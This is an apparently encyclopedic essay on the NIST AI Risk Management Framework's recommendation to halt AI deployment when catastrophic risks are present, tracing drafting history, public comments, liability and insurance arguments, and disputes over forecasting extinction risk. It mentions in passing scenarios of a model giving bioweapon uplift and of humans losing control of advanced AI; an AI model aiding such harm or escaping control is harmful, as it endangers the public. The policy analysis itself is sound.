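# Catastrophic risk as a ground for halting AI deployment

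## The NIST sentence and its three grounds for halting

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards, published general guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence in January 2023. In one sentence of that guidance, NIST recommends that an organisation stop developing and deploying an AI system when significant harm is imminent, when severe harm is occurring, or when catastrophic risks are present. The first two grounds are familiar from recalls of faulty cars. The third is more unusual, because the system may have hurt nobody and may never do so. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about whether catastrophic risk alone is enough reason to stop.

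### What the framework is

The guidance is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress directed NIST to write through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It is for organisations of any size and sector that design, build, deploy or use AI. It divides their work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify the risks of a system in its context), measure (assess them) and manage (act on them). Use of the framework is voluntary and NIST is not a regulator, so a company that ignores the sentence about stopping breaks no NIST rule.

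The framework defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring and the magnitude" of its consequences. A translation app that garbles one menu in fifty has a high probability of causing a small harm, while software that helps balance a national power grid may have a tiny probability of causing a very large one. NIST gives no formula for combining probability and magnitude, writing only that risk is "a function of" the two. The common method is to multiply them, so that a one-in-10,000 chance of 50,000 deaths equals five expected deaths, the same as the certain loss of five lives. NIST's wording leaves an organisation free to weigh very large harms more heavily than multiplication would.

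NIST uses "risk tolerance" to mean an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", and states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It says organisations should follow any limits already set by law or professional rules and, where none exist, define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The sentence about stopping is slightly at odds with this policy, because it is the closest NIST comes to setting a limit on acceptable risk.

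### The three grounds

The NIST sentence is in section 1.2.3 of the framework, which is about deciding which risks to deal with first. Its advice is that when an AI system "presents unacceptable negative risk levels", "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can sufficiently manage the risks. The sentence includes three examples of unacceptable risk. Each is a ground for halting, meaning a kind of finding that is enough to justify a stop.

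Deployment means making a system available for use, whether to the public, a few selected customers or the developer's own staff. Halting means withholding, suspending or withdrawing a system, or stopping work on it, until someone has its risks under control, so a halted system may come back. The phrase "in a safe manner" matters because a clinic that has come to depend on a piece of software, for example, could harm patients by switching it off in the middle of a shift.

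One of NIST's grounds for halting is that "significant negative impacts are imminent", meaning that they have not happened but people expect them soon. Suppose a hospital plans to switch on an AI dosing assistant on Monday, and on the Friday before, a pharmacist discovers that it confuses milligrams with micrograms in children's prescriptions. No child has taken a wrong dose yet, but everyone can see how the fault could soon injure one, so the hospital has little to argue about except how long the repair will take.

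Realised harm is harm that has happened or is happening, which NIST describes as "severe harms are actually occurring". A benefits office might find that its AI fraud-detection system has been cutting off payments to families who were entitled to them, and that some of them have since lost their homes. These families are evidence that the harm is not hypothetical, though the office may still dispute whether it was severe or how far the software caused it.

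An example of "catastrophic risks are present" would be an ordinary chatbot that testers find can coach an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If nobody has tried this and nobody can predict when someone will, a halt would rest entirely on estimates of how likely a user is to try, how likely the attempt is to work, and how many people would die. NIST does not define "catastrophic", and other bodies that use the word set different thresholds, some in deaths and some in billions of dollars of damage.

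Imminent and realised harms are events that are about to happen or already happening, whereas a catastrophic risk combines a probability with a magnitude. By NIST's definition, some risk exists wherever a bad outcome has any chance of occurring, and almost any capable general-purpose system has some chance, however remote, of contributing to a disaster. If "present" meant "above zero", nobody could deploy such a system. NIST cannot have intended that, because the same framework warns against trying to eliminate risk entirely. "Present" must therefore mean that the risk is high enough, but NIST does not state how high.

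In its section on measuring risk, NIST cautions that being unable to measure a system's risks does not imply that they are either high or low. It adds that some risks may be latent at one stage of a system's life and grow later, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use. A developer with no good test for a catastrophic risk therefore has no grounds in the framework for assuming that the risk is either absent or present.

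### How the wording changed

NIST developed this text in stages, adding and dropping references to large-scale harm along the way. In December 2021 it issued a concept paper, a short outline of the planned framework, which described AI effects that were "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". NIST advised anyone dealing with "catastrophic risks to society" to manage the combined risk from many unlikely but grave effects, and to keep increasingly powerful systems aligned, that is, acting as people intend. The passage did not mention stopping.

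The first full draft followed in March 2022. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) objected that nothing in the draft clearly corresponded to the concept paper's passage. The six signatories were researchers in AI safety, security and policy at the University of California, Berkeley. They acknowledged that the draft mentioned large-scale harm to the financial system or the global supply chain, and risks that might be latent at first and grow over time. But they wanted it to state the possibility of catastrophe explicitly, and suggested that NIST restore the concept paper's passage.

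Their reason was that new models such as GPT-3 and PaLM could serve as a common base for products in many industries. A flaw in one such model might make many of those products fail together, including ones on which lives depend. Barrett and colleagues also objected to a line in the draft about responding to new risks as they emerge. They argued that adapting as one goes is often sensible under uncertainty, but is inadequate on its own for hazards already identified as catastrophic and irreversible.

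The researchers had suggested that NIST restore the passage to its discussion of the challenges of managing AI risk. NIST instead put a considerably stronger passage there in its second draft, dated 18 August 2022. That draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) contained the first version of the halting sentence, with catastrophic risk as one of its three cases. The order of events makes it plausible, but does not establish, that the Berkeley letter had some influence. Five months later NIST published version 1.0, with the sentence reworded in several places.

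| Part of the sentence | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "In some cases where" | "In cases where" |
| Level of risk | "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| Link to the three grounds | none: they explain "highest risk" directly | "such as" |
| Imminent harm | "negative impacts are imminent" | "significant negative impacts are imminent" |
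| Realised harm | "severe harms are actually occurring" | unchanged |
| Catastrophic risk | "catastrophic risks are present" | unchanged |
| Condition for resuming | "sufficiently mitigated" | "sufficiently managed" |

The change from "highest" to "unacceptable" replaces a ranking with a standard. Some system in any collection will always be the riskiest, even if all of them are low-risk, and a company with five dangerous systems has only one that is the most dangerous. A system can be judged unacceptable regardless of how risky the others are. But someone has to set the standard, and NIST, which does not prescribe a risk tolerance, mostly leaves that to the organisation whose system is in question.

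Two small edits to the draft limit that freedom. The draft's advice applied only to "some" cases of the highest risk, so work could continue in others. Removing "some" extended the advice to every case of unacceptable risk. Adding "such as" made the three grounds examples of unacceptable risk, so other grounds could also qualify. Read plainly, the sentence does not let an organisation concede that a catastrophic risk is present and then declare it acceptable, because NIST has already named that situation as unacceptable. The organisation can still deny that the risk is present, and the framework provides no outside judge.

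The added word "significant" changes only the ground of imminent harm. Read literally, the August wording would have required halting a project over any imminent negative effect, even a confusing menu or a slow reply.

Replacing "mitigated" with "managed" is the edit most open to abuse. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but managing one is broader. The August draft's chapter on the manage function listed mitigating, transferring, sharing, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a risk. Under the August sentence, a developer had to make a system safer before resuming. Under the January sentence, a determined lawyer could argue that the developer had managed the risk by insuring against it or formally accepting it. The word "sufficiently" counts against that argument, and the argument would be a poor one for a risk of mass death because an insurance payout can't help the people who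 died. Even so, "managed" sets a weaker requirement than "mitigated".

NIST also moved the sentence. In August it ended the section on risk tolerance, where it limited the risk an organisation might choose to accept. In version 1.0 it is in the section on priorities, one paragraph after the warning that trying to remove all risk "can be counterproductive in practice". In that context, it looks more like the highest level of urgency than a limit. The wording of the catastrophic-risk ground did not change.

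### Two letters in support

NIST accepted comments on the second draft until 29 September 2022. Its *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists about 75 organisations and individuals that responded, including Google, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Civil Liberties Union. Two submissions explicitly supported the halting sentence.

One came from Daniel Eth, who wrote under his own name. He singled out the sentence as valuable, agreed that organisations should avoid development and deployment when the risks are high enough, and specifically endorsed including potential catastrophic risks among those that call for such caution. Elsewhere in the letter he asked NIST to put more weight on qualitative assessment, because readers who think of measurement as numerical may neglect risks that are hard to quantify. He did not connect these points, but the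 second bears on the first because a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no accident statistics. An organisation that counts only risks it can quantify would therefore seldom find catastrophic risk "present".

The Berkeley researchers also wrote again, in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022). They quoted the sentence in full, agreed with it and asked NIST to keep it. They believed there was "broad agreement" that organisations should give priority to the highest risks and that these include the three cases. Such agreement would not show support for halting, since people can agree that a risk deserves attention first without agreeing that it justifies a halt. The researchers cited no survey, and they were not neutral, since four of them had published a paper that year on standards for catastrophic AI risks.

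They did offer a precedent from NIST's own work on computer security. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework cites a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, whose entry on risk assessment cites SP 800-30, a 2012 guide to conducting risk assessments. Table H-3 of that guide is a scale for rating the impact of a security failure, and it includes criteria for a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society. So when NIST wrote of catastrophic risks in 2022, it was using a category that had been in its security guidance for ten years.

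The precedent gives weaker support for halting. Table H-3 is a scale of magnitude, which is half of what NIST means by risk, and rating a possible impact as catastrophic is a step in an assessment. UC Berkeley cited the table only to show that NIST had previously prompted organisations to identify such impacts, which it does. The material they cited contains no equivalent of the instruction to stop work on finding one.

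### Where the framework stands now

Version 1.0 is still the current text, but it may soon be replaced. In June 2026, NIST stated on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it was revising the document. By August, it had added a fuller notice above the online text of its *Executive Summary* (2023), saying that a new version was in progress and that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The halting sentence concerns none of those subjects, but the revision could still change it.

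ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. After an update on 30 September 2026, NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. No revised framework had appeared by early October 2026.

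People hold three main views on catastrophic risk as a ground for halting. Some think it must be a separate ground, because halting only after harm occurs is too late when the harm is vast and irreversible. Others would halt a system only for imminent or demonstrated harm, because they consider forecasts of catastrophe too speculative to justify the losses from stopping. A third group thinks developers or governments should set thresholds before anyone has a finished system to defend, specifying the level of risk or the model ability that will trigger a halt.

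## The case for making catastrophic risk a ground of its own

The case for making catastrophic risk a separate ground for halting has to explain what that ground would add to NIST's definition of risk. The definition already combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, so a large enough disaster should count as a high risk even when it is improbable. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute made this explicit in his response to NIST's request for information on the planned framework. He proposed the formula Risk = Probability × Consequence, where the probability covers a stated period. An organisation that used this formula would rate some unlikely disasters as important risks, so NIST would seem to have no need to mention catastrophe separately.

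Suppose hospitals across a country adopt prescribing software whose errors will almost certainly kill about 1,000 patients over the next year. Suppose also that a company releases a biology model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance, over the same year, of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people, but otherwise does no harm. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives about 1,000 expected deaths for each system.

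NIST's other grounds would be enough to halt the prescribing software, because its harm is imminent at launch and occurs soon afterwards. They would probably not be enough for the biology model, which has a 99.9% chance of harming no one during the year. By the time its harm is imminent, someone already has the pathogen. An organisation could still halt the model under NIST's general wording on unacceptable risk, but nothing would prompt it to do so.

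So there is a case for naming catastrophe even if the only aim is to treat equal risks equally. Supporters of the separate ground also have reasons, which the multiplication leaves out, for being stricter with the biology model than with the software.

### Severity can outweigh low probability

The argument from severity is that a risk can be unacceptable because of how severe the harm would be, as well as how likely it is. Some AI failures could be severe enough to make the risk unacceptable even if they are unlikely. An organisation should halt deployment when a risk is unacceptable, so an unlikely catastrophe can be a reason to halt.

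In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) defended the first two premises on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit based in Oxford. They thought the most important gap in NIST's first draft was the lack of discussion of catastrophic risks to society. They argued that even if such events are unlikely, their potential impact "warrants significant attention". Like the Berkeley researchers, they wanted NIST to restore the passage from the concept paper.

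If organisations multiplied probability by consequence correctly, this argument would not require a separate ground. The comments to NIST give some reasons to expect they won't. Baum worried that organisations would consider only the scenarios that seem most likely, and he wanted "consequence" to include harm to society as well as to the organisation itself. A company that counts only its own losses would treat a million deaths as no worse than its own bankruptcy. Schuett and Anderljung suspected that some organisations would engage only superficially with low-probability, high-impact risks and treat the framework as a box-ticking exercise. They recommended an internal audit function as a check.

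Small probabilities also add up across models, and a developer who assesses one model at a time will tend to miss this. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called this "accrued risk" in its comments on the same draft. A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster sounds tolerable for a single release. If 100 models each carried that chance independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5%, and with 693 models it would pass 50%.

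Schuett and Anderljung asked for more emphasis on catastrophic risks and guidance on assessing them, and Baum asked for procedures with appropriate sensitivity to them. A developer could meet all these requests without halting, by releasing the biology model and monitoring it carefully. The Future of Life Institute went further, asking NIST for clear guidance on when an organisation ought to stop developing a system or refrain from deploying it, and suggesting that some risks might deserve complete or partial prohibition. The sentence on halting appeared in NIST's next draft, so the institute's letter is at least as good a candidate for its origin as the one from Berkeley, although the timing doesn't prove that either was the source.

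The institute also told NIST that organisations should not use a system's benefits to offset its dangers. On a strict reading, a developer could not justify even a very small chance of catastrophe by pointing to the diseases its system would probably cure.

A risk can deserve attention without justifying a halt, so supporters need to explain why less drastic responses would not be enough. Organisations can normally reverse a bad decision, pay for the damage, or learn from the accident and build something safer. Each of these responses is much less useful when the accident is a catastrophe.

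### Some losses cannot be reversed

The argument from irreversibility compares two mistakes:

1. A developer who halts a safe system by mistake can release it later, having lost time and money.
2. A developer who releases a catastrophic system by mistake cannot bring back the dead, and may be unable to prevent further deaths.
3. When only one of two mistakes is correctable, and better evidence is likely to arrive, it makes sense to risk the correctable one while waiting.

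One difficulty is that death is irreversible at any scale. Neither the thousand hospital patients nor the million victims of the epidemic can be brought back, so the fact that people die cannot distinguish the two systems.

The two cases differ in whether a late halt works. If the hospitals notice the problem after 100 deaths and switch the software off, they prevent about 900 more. Withdrawing the biology model once the epidemic is spreading saves almost nobody from that epidemic, because the pathogen no longer depends on the model. The hospitals can therefore wait for evidence of harm before halting, though the early victims still die. For the biology model, a halt does much good only if it comes before there is any harm to observe.

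Some catastrophes might also destroy the institutions people would need to recover. Extinction is the most extreme case. But this applies only to the very largest disasters. COVID-19 killed more than a million people in the United States, yet the country's courts and hospitals kept working.

The argument is weakest in its first step, which may understate the harm of waiting. If the system on hold would have improved cancer treatment, some patients it could have saved will die during the delay, and those deaths can't be reversed either. The case for a halt is therefore clearest when the delay is short and the possible catastrophe is very large.

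### Compensation fails when the damage is too large

Most companies don't need permission to take ordinary risks. Under tort law, people they injure can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful. This works without anyone in government knowing how to make a product safe, which is a considerable advantage for a technology that regulators don't understand well.

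The argument from failed compensation is that liability does not work for catastrophes. Its premises are that liability restrains a developer only as far as the developer expects to pay, and that the developer would pay for little of the damage after a catastrophe. If both are true, something other than liability has to restrain the developer beforehand.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has done the most to develop the second premise. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophic scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explained that everyone might be dead, the legal system might have collapsed, or the damages might be larger than any company or insurer could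 pay.

Weil thought that the largest insurance policies cover around $10 billion. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, noted that US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, and concluded that a company could insure itself for 1,000 deaths but not 10,000. Weil agreed with the order of magnitude but said that courts tend to award somewhat less per death.

On these figures, the prescribing software would cause $10 billion of damage, about as much as an insurer might cover, and the epidemic would cause $10 trillion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the limit of commercial cover for a single company at no more than $20 billion, a little higher than Weil does. He estimates that all US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus available, so the epidemic would cost roughly nine times the whole industry's surplus.

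This greatly affects a developer's incentives. If a company with $20 billion in assets and no insurance releases the prescribing software, it can expect to pay out $10 billion. If it releases the biology model, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything it owns, so its expected payment is $20 million. The expected deaths are the same, but the financial reason for caution is 500 times weaker. The gap is smaller for richer companies, but it remains large. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A company with $500 billion would have an expected payment of $500 million, which is still only a twentieth of the expected damage. An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot pay, but even four companies of that size could cover only a fifth of the $10 trillion.

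Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main reason developers take too much risk. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against accidents. He sees other distortions as at least as important, including the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research, and he proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks. His doubt is reasonable. As he points out, in the usual model of the problem, a company cares only about the money it has now, and not about its future profits or anything it values besides money. But if founders care little about the money, larger damages will not make them much more careful, so liability would still be a weak safeguard.

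Victims may also lose because they cannot prove fault. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in a one-page summary of a model liability bill that proving negligence is an impossible burden when developers hold the evidence about design, training and safety inside their laboratories. But the families of the hospital patients would face the same obstacle, so this is a better argument for changing liability law than for singling out catastrophe.

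According to Weil's summary of his article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, US courts do not currently treat declining to build or deploy an AI system as a reasonable precaution in negligence cases. A victim therefore cannot win by arguing that the developer should have stopped. NIST's sentence might eventually help such a victim. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) suggests that courts and insurers may come to expect developers to use the NIST framework as part of due care.

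Weil himself wants to repair liability rather than replace it with a rule about halting. He would let courts add punitive damages, beyond the victim's own loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer had been risking a much larger one. In the AXRP interview he imagines a system that might kill a million people, with a probability of 0.01%, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of 0.0001%. With eight billion people alive, those risks come to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths, or $81 billion at $10 million a life. If only one smaller accident were likely to reach a court, the damages in that case would have to cover the whole sum, and the developer might be unable to pay it.

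*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, also objects that such damages would be unprecedented and perhaps unconstitutional, that suitable smaller accidents might be hard to find, and that developers would receive only a noisy signal about what to fix. Private markets offer little help so far. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They estimate that five developers each paying $10 million a year could at first support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which would compensate for at most 50 deaths.

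Weil's proposals would still produce halts. He would require developers to carry insurance that scales with a system's dangerous capabilities, so a developer that could not find an affordable policy could not train or deploy the system. He also told AXRP that a developer who sees a one in a million chance of extinction should wait, perhaps six months, for better safety tools. Under his proposals, the developer or its insurer would decide whether to halt under financial pressure, whereas NIST only recommends halting.

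### Trial and error needs errors that people survive

Engineers often learn how to make a product safe by studying its failures. According to the argument from lost learning, this method works only if the failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to the large ones to be informative. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, the lesson comes too late, so developers have to control the risk before they have any accidents to learn from.

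Engineers could improve the prescribing software by trial and error. It kills nearly three patients a day, so a month of careful monitoring would reveal about 80 deaths, and engineers could see whether a new version reduced the rate. The biology model would usually cause no deaths to study, and even 50 releases without a disaster would barely help its developer distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 per release from a risk of 1 in 100. The chance of such a record would be 95% at the lower risk and 61% at the higher.

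Baum warned NIST that many developers would be poorly equipped to estimate the probability or consequences of novel and rare events, for which they would have little or no real-world data. Reti and Weil give the lack of a damage record as one reason insurers cannot price extreme AI risks.

This argument assumes that no smaller accidents will come first, which is doubtful. People in AI safety call such accidents warning shots, and nobody knows how common they will be. If a careless user of the biology model is likely to cause a small, contained outbreak before anyone causes a large one, developers will probably get a chance to learn from it, and the argument is much weaker. In the discussion beneath *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that his scheme would not work well if developers expect few warning shots. He also warns that liability could push companies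 to eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk.

The arguments from irreversibility, compensation and learning show only that someone has to control the risk in advance, and halting is one way to do that. A company might instead make the biology model refuse dangerous requests, or offer it only to laboratories it has checked. The arguments support a halt when no such measure is ready or good enough, which fits NIST's advice to stop until the organisation can sufficiently manage the risks.

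### Pascal's mugging

Critics object that this kind of reasoning would forbid everything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. In the story, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and claims that he will otherwise use magic powers to kill a vast number of people. You are almost sure he is lying, but however small a probability you give his claim, he can name enough victims to make handing over the wallet look like the better choice.

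The same trick can be used against AI systems. A one in eight million chance of human extinction amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, as many as the prescribing software would cause. No developer could prove that a translation app's chance of contributing to extinction is lower than that. If future generations count as victims, an even smaller probability is enough to reach 1,000 expected deaths. Halting a system would not be safe either, because there is a tiny chance that it would have helped prevent a catastrophe. A rule that counts such small probabilities would therefore forbid both releasing a system and withholding it, which gives no guidance.

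Supporters can reply that a catastrophic risk should count only if it has a credible mechanism, meaning a chain of specific steps from the system to the harm, with some evidence for each step. For the biology model, the steps might be that the model gives correct advice a novice could not easily find elsewhere, someone who intends to kill gets access to the model, that person can obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, and the resulting pathogen spreads widely. Scientists and security experts can investigate each of these steps. The mugger offers no such steps, and he adds no evidence by raising the number of victims.

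This requirement also helps with the data problem because, as Baum pointed out, developers may be better at assessing the factors behind a rare event than at estimating its probability directly. Several comments to NIST named mechanisms. Schuett and Anderljung cited research on how people could use drug-discovery systems to identify new toxins. The Foundation for American Innovation described cyberattacks or malfunctions in AI systems that support decisions in energy, transport and health care. It did not estimate how likely these were, and a case for halting needs some estimate of probability as well as a mechanism.

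*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in repeated rounds, of 272 AI experts in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the results, the experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trajectories. A 10% risk is too large to dismiss as Pascal's mugging, which involves a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Still, these are judgements rather than observed frequencies, and they concern broad areas such as false information and the centralisation of power, so they do not identify a particular system to halt.

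Views about extinction vary more. Trout cites expert works that take the possibility seriously, including *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. He reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, has put the chance at 10% to 20% within three decades. Trout acknowledges that experts have reached little consensus on AI catastrophes in general.

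One problem with requiring a mechanism is that a detailed story tends to sound more convincing than a vague one, even though every added step makes it less likely. If five steps each have an even chance of happening, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. If each has a one in ten chance, the sequence has a 1 in 100,000 chance. A developer or regulator would need evidence about the weakest steps as well as a plausible account of how the steps fit together.

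The requirement also leaves out dangers that nobody can yet describe. This is awkward for people who worry most about future systems with unfamiliar abilities, since the mechanism may become clear only after release. The strictest forms of the precautionary principle would cover such dangers by requiring the developer to show that none exist. But no developer can rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, so a halting rule that included them would again stop every system.

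## The case for halting only on imminent or demonstrated harm

If a rule covering unknown dangers would stop every system, an organisation might do better to halt only for imminent or demonstrated harm. Under this narrower rule, hospitals would switch off the prescribing software once the deaths appeared in their records. The developer of the biology model could keep it on the market until somebody was about to use it to start an epidemic, or already had.

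Anyone who defends the narrower rule has to accept that outcome or explain what else would protect people. Few defend the rule in its pure form. The best case for it combines arguments from groups that agree on little else: trade associations that object to halts based on missing data, researchers who distrust forecasts of catastrophe, and critics who want to focus on the people AI is hurting now.

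### Missing data and the human baseline

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, commented in 2022 on the second draft of NIST's AI risk management framework. It asked NIST to explain what an organisation should do about a risk it cannot measure. ITI wanted the framework to state that being unable to measure a system's risk "does not imply that an AI system poses high or infinite risk". It added that missing data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology.

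Nobody has data on the harm a new technology does until people start using it, so halting deployment for lack of data would prevent anyone from collecting the data that could justify lifting the halt.

ITI's claim is still too weak to support the narrower rule. If testers have watched the biology model help novices make a dangerous virus, the developer has evidence of danger even without recorded deaths. ITI was also objecting to halts on a whole technology or use, whereas the NIST sentence is about a single system. ITI itself warned that limits in measuring risk could lead people to overlook some harms.

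The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) asked NIST to discuss a "human-baseline approach", which compares an AI system with the human work it replaces instead of with "vague AI-related risks". ITI made the same request in almost identical words.

Suppose doctors in our hospitals would make prescribing errors that kill 3,000 patients a year if they worked without the software, and the software's errors kill 1,000. The software then saves 2,000 lives a year, and halting it because severe harm is "actually occurring" would be a terrible mistake. The comparison with human performance is therefore at least as much of a problem for halting on demonstrated harm as for halting on catastrophic risk.

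For the biology model, the baseline is what the same people could do with textbooks, search engines and older software. Researchers call the extra ability a system gives someone "uplift". If half the people the model might help to start an epidemic would have succeeded without it, the model adds 500 expected deaths rather than 1,000, which could still be far too high a risk.

NIST seems to have listened to some of this. In the second draft, NIST wrote only that poorly understood risks are difficult to measure. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the online text of the corresponding part of version 1.0, adds that unmeasured risks are not necessarily high or low. It also has new entries on human baselines and on the lack of consensus about "robust and verifiable measurement methods", a phrase that appears in ITI's letter. The timing and shared wording suggest that ITI had some influence but don't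 prove it, since dozens of other organisations commented on the same draft.

If NIST did take the caution from ITI, it changed the meaning by adding "low", so a company cannot cite the caution as a reason to carry on. NIST did not adopt ITI's line about halting, and it kept catastrophic risk as a ground for halting. Neither ITI nor the Chamber had asked NIST to remove that ground.

### Can anyone estimate the probability of catastrophe?

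Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the most detailed argument against basing policy on forecasts of AI catastrophe. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) concentrates on existential risk, by which they mostly mean human extinction. They argue that a forecaster who wants to persuade a sceptic needs relevant past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that nobody forecasting extinction from AI has any of these.

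An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. AI has never caused human extinction, so forecasters have borrowed other reference classes, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can learn nothing from these about the most important questions, which are whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

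A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroid strikes, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. These methods work because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event.

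Without cases or a theory, forecasters fall back on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with training and a strong record in forecasting) spent months trying to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

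| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' higher estimates are at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower ones. The organisers noted that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why comparing forecasters' track records would not settle whose estimates of rare events to trust. In it, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, 10,000 times too high.

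The forecasters differ on only 1% of events. The logarithmic scoring rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Under this rule, the second forecaster's average score is worse by roughly ε², or 0.0001, where ε is her 1% floor. Individual scores vary much more than that by luck, with a variance of about 0.1. Averaging over N events reduces the standard deviation to √(0.1/N), which is much smaller than ε² only when N is on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million events. With the Brier score, another common rule, the gap is about ε³ and the number of events needed is on the order of a trillion.

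These figures assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and with the other assumptions unchanged, about 100,000 questions would be enough. That is still far more than anyone will ever answer, so a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for an entire career without visibly affecting her record.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters exaggerate the risk. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule adds an incentive to overestimate, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. They mention that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk but do not examine them, so this part of the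 argument is one-sided.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these probability estimates. A 1% chance of losing billions of lives would justify drastic measures, including stopping AI development, so in their view a government should be able to explain where the 1% came from. They believe a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

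I think most of this is right about extinction forecasts, and others with no stake in the dispute agree.

The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that data on past deaths are not a reliable guide to the risk of extinction. Extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about. The same problem affects a rule of halting only on imminent or demonstrated harm, since a clean record is poor evidence about a system with new abilities.

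In the best short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader commented that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but that forecast has no reference class behind it either. Their recommendation to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates is easier to defend, though the range should include high estimates, as the reader added.

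Another reply is that a decision may not need a precise number. A doctoral researcher in risk analysis, commenting on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that such probabilities matter only in relation to specific decisions, so an analyst should first find the probability at which the decision would change. If a government would act on any extinction risk above 0.1%, for example, both medians in the tournament would be high enough for it to act, even though they differ by a factor of eight. This doesn't end the dispute, because at least a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates close to zero.

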